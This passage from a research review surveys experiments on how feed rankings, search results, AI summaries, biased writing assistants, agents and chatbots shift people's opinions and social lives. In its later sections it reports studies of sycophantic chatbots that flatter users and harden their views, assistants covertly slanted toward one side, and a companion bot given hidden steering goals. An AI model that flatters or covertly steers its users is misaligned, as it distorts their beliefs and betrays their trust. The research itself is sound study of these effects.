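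One likely reason is that little of what people see on Facebook is political: 6.9% of the median user's feed. At that rate, someone who saw 267 posts a day, the average in the control group, would have seen about 18 political ones. Perhaps ten of those would have come from like-minded sources, and the experiment would have removed three or four. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that people get information from many other places and that views are hard to change during a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them.

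### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In early November 2020, while these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about the election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) showed that the changes reduced misinformation in the feeds of Guess and colleagues' control group, which still used the algorithm. Views of misinformation fell by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News.

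This matters most for the experiment's finding on misinformation. People on the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content than people on the algorithmic one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures contributed to this difference, so it may not show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects its users. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different algorithm might have given different results, but Bagchi and colleagues object that the control group's algorithm changed during the study.

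The criticism limits what can be concluded from the null result, because for part of the study Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of the algorithm. If the ordinary version polarizes people more, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of turning it off. But the criticism doesn't show that attitudes would have changed under normal conditions. The experiment on like-minded sources is less vulnerable to this objection, because both of its groups kept an algorithmic feed and presumably got the same emergency changes.

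Academic control over the analysis doesn't stop a platform from changing its algorithm in the middle of a study. Nyhan and colleagues report that the academics took no money from Meta, that the lead authors had the final say over the text and that Meta could not block publication, but none of these safeguards covers the algorithm itself. Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X and still list possible algorithm changes among the limitations of their experiment.

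### Reranking hostile posts

The Meta experiments changed the order or sources of posts regardless of their content. Piccardi and colleagues instead used a language model to check every political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

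In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds were at least 5% political, a threshold that 73% of those screened met. The 1,256 people who completed the study used X with its normal ranking for three days. Those in the treatment groups then used it with an altered ranking for seven days. The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, a browser extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it took hostile posts that matched the user's political leaning from other participants' feeds and added them to the user's feed.

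| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with the control group | 91% fewer | 23% more |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in surveys inside the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |

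Both final effects were barely statistically significant, but they went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and the surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. They found that the effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Few participants seem to have realised what was happening. About 74% said that the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. The altered feeds also had no measurable effect on how much people used the site. While scrolling, people shown fewer hostile posts felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people shown more hostile posts felt angrier and sadder by similar amounts. These effects were no longer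 detectable in the final survey.

Adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. This would be expected if Nyhan and colleagues' warning is correct, but the confidence intervals are too wide to establish it. The two experiments also differed in which posts they moved.

The size of the change to participants' feeds may explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on polarization when the Meta experiments didn't. Hostile political posts made up 10.6% of what their participants saw before the experiment, and the extension removed nearly all of them. In the Meta experiment on like-minded sources, uncivil content was 3.15% of what the control group saw and 2.81% of what the treatment group saw. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the gap between the two reductions is large.

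Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement one day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the change in warmth lasted.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether a feed could reduce polarization over a longer period and on several platforms. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. Starting in September 2024, they used a browser extension to apply these methods to Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five methods or to the platforms' usual ranking.

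| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 (significant) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal expressing doubts about immigration | −0.020 |
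| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings | −0.044 (significant) |
| All five combined | | −0.027 (significant) |

The combined effect is tiny and would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The polarization index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a change that was significant only at the 10% level.

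The result for the index could also be due to chance. It was one of ten primary outcomes and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. But all five rankers reduced polarization, and the effect was similar in size to Levy's. The agreement between rankers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five were compared with the same control group.

Trust in other people rose slightly. Stray and colleagues detected no change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even the Add News ranker didn't make people better at telling real headlines from false ones. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers.

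The rankers reduced average daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A less polarizing feed therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, though users may like it less.

The treatment was weak for most participants. On average, they actively used the three platforms for only about eight and a half minutes a day in the browser where the extension worked, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day (the median was 19), and the researchers had told them to use it only in a browser. If a platform applied a ranker on every device, the effect might be larger than 0.027 SD.

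Stray and colleagues describe the experiment as lasting six months, but the final survey took place in January 2025, three to four months after the rankers started. They cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and argue that the effect should continue for as long as the ranker runs. The experiment doesn't show what happens after the ranker stops.

A meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite found that one-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as a single conversation or video, have an average effect of 5.4 points on the thermometer. That is more than three times the rankers' effect, but a one-off attempt reaches each person only once and its effect may fade, while a platform could run a ranker on all its users indefinitely.

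### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own feeds in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. Some people therefore turned the algorithm on, others turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

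| | Chronological throughout | Turned algorithm on | Algorithm throughout | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account (among those who shared their account names) | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

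The researchers combined all their questions about policy priorities, the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved them an estimated 0.02 SD in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a leftward shift at least half as large as the rightward shift from turning the algorithm on.

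Neither change affected which party people identified with or how polarized they were. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues are easier to shift than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

An effect of 0.12 SD is about a third of the immediate effect of the overt chatbot conversation about basic income, and more than three times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument. These ratios are rough because the studies covered different subjects. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user brought up a relevant subject, while X's feed showed people political content whenever they opened it.

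The effect seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why turning the algorithm off changed nothing

The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists, and far fewer from news organisations. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but turning it off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

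Gauthier and colleagues checked what this did to the chronological feed. About 15% of its posts came from conservative accounts among people who had stayed on that feed throughout, compared with about 24% among people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. If someone in the second group had then turned the algorithm off, her chronological feed would have had more conservative posts than before, because she had chosen to follow the accounts that wrote them.

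Turning the algorithm on therefore changes the feed and the list of accounts a person follows, while turning it off changes only the feed. The results for the four groups in the table fit this explanation. People who turned the algorithm on ended up with views similar to those of people who had used it all along, and people who turned it off kept their views. But the evidence on followed accounts comes from fewer than half of the participants, and the evidence on feed content comes from even fewer.

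Brief exposure to an algorithmic feed can also have lasting effects by changing which accounts a person follows. Someone might forget every post the algorithm showed her one week and still see new posts every day from an account she started following that week.

### Whether this explains the Meta results

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. By then, most users had probably spent years on algorithmic feeds. Moving them to a chronological feed removed the algorithm but not the Pages and accounts they had started following while using it. If the algorithm had originally had a substantial effect on attitudes, but mainly through those Pages and accounts, Guess and colleagues would still have found no change.

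The explanation also fits experiments in which people gave up a platform and so no longer saw even posts from accounts they followed. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

This explanation works less well for the experiment on like-minded sources, because Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from the friends, Pages and groups they followed that shared their politics, and attitudes still didn't change. They also found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, although newer users had had less time to build up a list of accounts under the algorithm. The small amount of political content on Facebook seems a better explanation. The followed accounts may also have already changed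 people's views, and seeing fewer of their posts for three months may not have reversed that.

The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The index in the X experiment runs from liberal to conservative, while several of Nyhan and colleagues' measures track how closely people's views match their own side's. If a feed moved everyone to the right, conservatives would match their side more closely and liberals less closely, and the two changes could partly cancel out.

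The findings on affective polarization are largely consistent. Turning the algorithm on or off on X had no effect on it, and neither did the changes Meta made to Facebook. The experiments that reduced it selected posts based on their content, such as hostility, or added news from outside the feed.

X in 2023 also had more political content than Facebook in 2020, a different owner and an algorithm that favoured one side. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might produce no average shift. The best test of the explanation would randomly assign new users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed before they had followed anyone.

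### Who took part and what the experiments missed

The estimated effect of turning on X's algorithm comes from the 1,206 people who had rejected the default setting and began on the chronological feed, 580 of whom turned the algorithm on. They were slightly older and better educated than other participants and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to remove such differences and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. Someone who chooses a chronological feed because she dislikes being steered might be harder to influence than the average user, or she might be easier to influence because she has had less practice ignoring an algorithm's recommendations.

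The researchers also had to trust most participants to use the right feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. In the smaller group whose settings the researchers could see, 89% were on the correct feed.

Many people left these experiments early. In the X experiment, 22% of those who completed the first survey didn't complete the last one, and the rate was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds. A check for the bias this could cause didn't overturn the results. A much larger share dropped out of the experiment by Stray and colleagues. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Similar proportions dropped out with and without an altered feed, which makes the comparison between groups more credible. But people who keep a research extension on their computer for months may not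 respond to a feed as others do.

None of these experiments could measure how a change in one person's feed affects other people. Someone who sees fewer hostile posts might write fewer herself, and her friends would then see fewer too. If some of those friends were in the control group, the measured difference between the groups would shrink. Information spread this way between roommates in Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing.

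A change to a whole platform would also affect what politicians, journalists and other prominent users post. These users would have less reason to write hostile posts if such posts stopped reaching a large audience. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. This is plausible, but people who make a living from attention might learn to write posts that are just as divisive but score well with the new ranker.

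### Arguments inside the feed

Posts often contain arguments. An activist on X who calls the investigations into Trump an attack on democracy is making a claim that readers can reject, and may give reasons for it. X's algorithm showed people more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations, which changed both the arguments they read and the events they heard about. The experiment shows that selecting posts can shift opinions, but it doesn't show how much opinions would have shifted if none of the posts had argued for anything.

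The Add News ranker came closest to separating the effect of experience from that of argument, because it mainly added reports from outlets chosen for reliability and a balance of political leanings. It had the largest estimated effect on polarization of the five rankers, though it didn't clearly outperform the others. But news reports can include arguments from the people they quote, and the ranker may have worked simply by making other posts a smaller part of the feed.

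A cleaner experiment would rerank only posts that don't argue for anything, such as accurate reports of individual crimes, and then ask people how common crime is. Stray and colleagues asked one similar question, about how far participants thought the average supporter of the other party would justify political violence. The answers didn't detectably change, but none of the five rankers was designed to select posts about violence.

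## Experiments on AI assistants, agents and companions

People often scroll through a feed without looking for anything in particular, but they usually go to an AI assistant with a purpose, such as answering a question, writing a message, making a booking or finding company. The assistant therefore already has their attention, which the covert chatbot in the eight-week trial on basic income had to wait for. It can also influence them without arguing, by putting some sources first, suggesting the next sentence, drawing up a shortlist, or making it unnecessary to ask another person.

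### Search rankings

Researchers tested this kind of influence with search engines before chatbots were common. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) found across five experiments in two countries that rankings favouring one candidate could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, define that percentage as the increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side, which is easy to misread as the increase in that side's share. In their experiment on whether AI is useful or dangerous, 246 people saw a biased ranking, and the number who preferred the side it favoured rose from 124 to 155. That is a 25% increase, but the side's share rose by only 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. On an 11-point scale, the average shift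 was about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the effect of one overt conversation with a chatbot.

Epstein and Li ran three experiments with 1,137 Americans who had said they held no strong beliefs about their topic. Participants could search for up to 15 minutes among 30 real web pages, listed six at a time. A biased ranking ran from the pages most in favour of one view to the pages most against it, while the control group's ranking alternated between the sides. The number of people choosing the favoured view rose by 31% for fracking and by 18% for whether people are born gay. The researchers measured opinions straight after the search, so the experiments don't show how long the shifts lasted.

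A ranking might change people's views by making them give extra weight to whatever comes first, or by determining what they read. To try to separate these explanations, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave people with mild opinions ten results, half supporting a view and half opposing it, and varied only the order. Attitudes changed by similar amounts whatever the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view supported by most of the results they read. Rankings therefore seem to change minds mainly by filling the first page with results from one side. The Reddit experiment on feeds also suggests this, since a post's position affected whether people chose it but not how trustworthy they found it.

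As in the experiment on X's feeds, changing the ranking also changed which arguments people read.

In Epstein and Li's experiment on AI, 38% of the people given a biased ranking reported the bias when the researchers asked whether anything had bothered them. But Epstein and Robertson could hide the bias well enough that people showed no awareness of it. In one of their experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who spotted the bias shifted even further than everyone else. The people who spotted it may have differed from the others in many ways, so this doesn't show that awareness is useless.

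Randomly assigning warnings is a better test. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0% with no warning, 22.1% with an alert and 13.8% with a more detailed alert. The alerts also led people to spend more time on lower-ranked results. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the effect.

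### Slanted summaries

Search engines now often put an AI-generated summary above the results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one-sided summaries. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, everyone got the same 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The control group saw only these results. The other groups also saw a 100-word summary of them, written by a language model instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

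| Shift towards the summary's side, compared with no summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intention to consume or use it | 0.09 SD (not significant) | 0.21 SD |
| Support for policy | 0.04 SD (not significant) | 0.23 SD |

Two people who saw the same 12 search results but opposite summaries would end up about half a standard deviation apart in attitude.

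All the information in the summaries also appeared elsewhere on the page, and people who saw one didn't spend detectably longer reading. Selecting and condensing the material therefore had an effect of its own, though the experiment can't separate this from any special trust people place in an AI overview. People who trusted AI more did tend to shift further. A summary of benefits also had more effect on the attitudes of people less familiar with the topic.

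A summary of harms shifted attitudes slightly more (0.17 SD) at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. This fits reasonably well with what Draws and colleagues found for ordinary results.

Participants could have checked the summary against the results below it, but they couldn't click on those results, and half the participants finished the study in under five minutes. Someone really deciding whether to give her child raw milk might read more, or she might stop at the summary because it seemed to answer her question.

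### Writing with a biased assistant

An assistant can also influence what people write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text about a second and a half after they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a different one or ignore it. For one group, the researchers had configured the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. They did not tell participants about this.

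People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and accepted only 11.5% of them whole, so they weren't simply accepting suggestions to finish sooner.

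In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD in the other direction, so merely having an assistant can't explain the shifts.

The posts shifted by about 0.5 SD in independent judges' ratings, more than twice as much as the writers' own views shifted in the survey. The fastest writers followed the assistant most closely, which suggests that convenience explains some of the gap. Anyone who read only the posts would overestimate how much the assistant had changed people's minds.

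Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Of those it agreed with, 10% said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked people for their original opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly affected their answers.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered follow-up experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some used an assistant that favoured testing, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing unaided.

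The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as many points as the overt conversation about basic income. It also had more effect than the list. This is one of the closest comparisons available between the two routes to influence, because both groups received the AI's case for testing, but one group read it as an argument and the other saw it in suggestions while writing. The comparison is imperfect because the suggestions responded to what each person had just typed and arrived while they were working on the subject, so the advantage could come from relevance or timing rather than from writing itself.

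The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its side, and the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no difference to the shift.

Warnings helped people who were searching but not people who were writing, possibly because the searchers could act on them more easily. A searcher who learns that a ranking is biased can scroll down, as many did. A writer has no list of opposing suggestions to check, so she would have to work out what she would have thought without the assistant, and a general warning doesn't help her do that. The students who knew only that a computer had hidden some coloured balls from them had a similar problem.

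### Why writing a view may move the writer

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People who have written something they don't fully believe may feel uncomfortable, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and adjust their opinion to match. People without firm opinions may infer their views from what they have written, as self-perception theory predicts. Or writers may spend several minutes thinking about one side's reasons, which then come to mind first when they answer the survey. This last process, called biased scanning, is a form of selection in which the skewed sample is in the writer's own memory.

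The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words, which somewhat favours biased scanning. But those people may still have written in the direction the suggestions pointed, and they chose for themselves whether to accept any.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion often arrived before they had finished, and they switched to judging whether they agreed with it. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers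 felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

The writers did control each sentence. Each suggestion is a claim that a writer can read and reject, as with an argument. But the slant is in the whole series of suggestions and in the ideas that were never suggested, so a writer can approve every sentence and still finish with a one-sided essay. Fact-checking each report in a selective feed misses the feed's slant for the same reason.

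How much this matters outside a laboratory is uncertain. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant, with 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supporting the intended side. The researchers also paid people to write about a contested subject, while most emails don't concern subjects like fracking. Only the immediate effects are known, since neither group of researchers tested whether they last or build up with use. But an assistant with a consistent slant would push all its users in the same direction. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both papers, described this influence as "the subtlest of manipulations" to Science News for its article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

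AI writing assistance can also mislead readers about the writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and judged what the writers were like. With AI, writers came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers pointed them out.

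When Röttger and colleagues trained models to avoid the distortions that writers objected to, writers accepted less of the text. Among a further 8,798 readers, writing from AIs that distorted more was also more persuasive. If many people write with AI this way, readers of a discussion would see stronger opinions than the writers actually hold, even though no algorithm selected the posts and every writer approved her own.

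### Agents that choose for their users

An agent that returns three contractors, three job applicants or three news articles has in effect ranked all the options and discarded everything below third place. If people adopt the view supported by most of what they read, a shortlist should influence them at least as much as a ranking does. The remedy that worked for searchers is also unavailable, because users have no lower-ranked results to look at.

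An agent can change what its user does without changing what she believes. If it books her a train when she would have flown, her opinion of trains and planes may stay the same. Studies that record only the final choice therefore can't show whether agents influence beliefs.

An agent can even serve its user well while making her picture of the world less accurate. Suppose an agent approaches ten landlords for a woman looking for a flat. Six refuse to bargain, and the agent shows her the best two offers from the other four. She gets a cheaper flat than she would have found alone. But she never hears about the six refusals, so she may conclude that landlords are generally flexible, even though the agent said nothing about landlords in general, and vote against a law to protect tenants.

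An agent's choice may also influence its user directly, because she may treat it as evidence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's answer, with no explanation, and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. The AI was biased, and people's judgements became more biased after they worked with it.

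So an AI's verdict can change a judgement without any argument. But the participants knew that the AI had been trained for the task, and many sets of faces were presumably hard to judge, so deferring to it was reasonable. People may be less willing to defer to an AI about which party would manage the economy better.

A direct test would randomly assign people to search for themselves, use an agent that draws up a representative shortlist, or use one that draws up a slanted shortlist. A fourth group would get the slanted shortlist with an argument for it, to show how much argument adds. The researchers would record what everyone chose, then ask about the options left off the list, such as how many landlords bargain or how many candidates support a policy. A month later, they would ask again and have people make a new choice without the agent. A political version could adapt *The Answer Bot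 Effect (ABE)*, in which undecided voters got spoken answers about candidates from a simulation of Amazon's Alexa. The assistant would instead choose which of the candidates' own statements to play and add nothing itself.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can also influence someone by agreeing with her. Researchers call the tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy. Sycophancy is on the border between argument and curation. The chatbot may give reasons for a view the user already holds, but the system mainly changes how much disagreement she meets.

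In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they considered the challenging one highly biased. Talking to the sycophantic chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

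Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy, the one-sided selection of facts and validation. The selection of facts accounted for the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. If that is right, a chatbot could be warm without making its users more extreme, provided it didn't leave out inconvenient facts. How much people like a chatbot would also be a poor guide to how much it is changing their views.

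Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments on personal disputes, with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This change in belief is consequential if it leads someone to stop speaking to a family member.

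A chatbot can become agreeable even when instructed to disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people either debate one of 50 controversial topics with a chatbot instructed to oppose them or read a fixed statement of the opposing view. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position shifted much more, towards that of the person it was debating. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about the participant.

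People's opinions changed less than in the largest experiments on AI persuasion, where they shifted by ten points or more. Researchers told the models in those experiments to be persuasive, whereas a chatbot that keeps conceding ground isn't persuasive. Jiang and colleagues' study also had fewer than 100 people in each of its three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between them. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to test her opinion might get a brief challenge followed by growing agreement, and conclude that her view had survived a serious debate.

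These experiments mostly measured the effects of a short exchange. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, followed people for longer. The effect named in its title is on people's attitude to human company, not on political extremity. The two could still reinforce each other if people who find friends tiring after using an agreeable chatbot see less of the friends who would have disagreed with them.

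### Companions and attachment

A companion is a chatbot that people use for company. *AI Companions*, a Stanford report by Linthicum and colleagues (2026), calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", because people also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for support or romance. The report finds evidence of benefits, such as less loneliness, and harms, such as dependency, and treats the overall effect as an open question.

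Most experiments on companions measure attachment or wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to randomly vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its user. Their trials lasted several weeks and involved 3,532 people in total. People became more attached to models that sought a relationship, but there was little sign of change in their wellbeing.

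Neither result shows that a companion can change its user's beliefs. Someone can miss a chatbot when it is gone and still ignore what it says about immigration. Attachment might make users more receptive, since people tend to listen to those they are fond of, and it would almost certainly keep them talking. Researchers could test whether attachment makes users easier to influence by varying both how strongly a companion seeks a relationship and whether it favours one side of an issue. If it does, a companion's slant should change users' beliefs more when the companion seeks a relationship more strongly.

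For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it a hidden, non-political goal for each conversation. Over a month, 22 adults talked with it for about 75 hours in total. The researchers then interviewed them, showed them parts of their conversations and finally revealed what Day had been trying to do.

Participants had noticed some of the steering. When Day kept returning to a subject to get a fuller answer, some of them felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was taking over the conversation. But they also set limits, gave minimal answers or teased it, and Yun and colleagues conclude that control shifted between participants and Day from turn to turn. Learning about the hidden goals made some people feel more in charge and left others disenchanted.

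The study had 22 participants and no control group, so it can't measure how well steering works, only describe how it feels. It examined people's sense of control over a conversation, and people could feel in control while their opinions shifted, as those with biased writing assistants did.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Unlike the people in the companion studies, most people use AI assistants for practical tasks rather than company, but the assistants could affect their social lives too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this by taking assistants away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of whom used it mostly for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services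 and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT any messages from other devices.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, compared with one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial ended | −0.16 SD |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 SD |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Number of social interactions reported each day | +0.15 SD |
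| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 SD (not significant) |

The average increase in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the gap between the groups grew significantly over the two weeks. The trial found no significant effect on people's emotional state or general wellbeing. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also found little change in wellbeing.

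When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and about as many described little or no change. Around 8% said they had turned to other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues.

The effects are small, and the trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, so people who expected to feel less lonely without AI may have answered accordingly. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. More of the control group dropped out (26%, compared with 14%), although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the heaviest or most dependent users may not have taken part.

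An assistant that only answers questions still curates a user's experience when it replaces human contact. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning her mother may get one just as good, but she misses the rest of the call, in which her mother might have complained about the new bus timetable or said how she was going to vote. The assistant has changed whom she talks to, and therefore what she hears, without arguing for anything. This effect doesn't have to be intended, just as a feed can leave out a subject she cares about because it has no record of her interest.

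The trial didn't test whether this changes what people believe. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, wellbeing, social life, work and use of AI, but not beliefs about politics or anything else. Other evidence shows how an effect could arise. Roommates in Beijing told each other news that censors had blocked, and Brazilians who talked with political opponents found them less hostile than expected. Assistants that replace conversations would prevent some of these exchanges.

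The effect could also go the other way. People mostly ask favours of family, friends and colleagues, who tend to share their opinions, and an assistant might give them a broader range of views than those people would. The direction depends on which conversations disappear. Researchers repeating the trial could investigate this by asking participants whom they had talked to and whether they usually agreed with them. They could also ask factual questions about local life, such as what the neighbours think of a planned housing development, since people learn the answers mainly from each other.

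## Audits, surveys and case reports from systems in use

In most experiments on assistants, the researchers built in the bias. Their results show what a biased assistant can do to its users, but not how biased real assistants are. Outsiders can find that out with an audit, by recording what a working system gives its users. Surveys estimate how many people use such systems, and case reports describe what happened to particular people.

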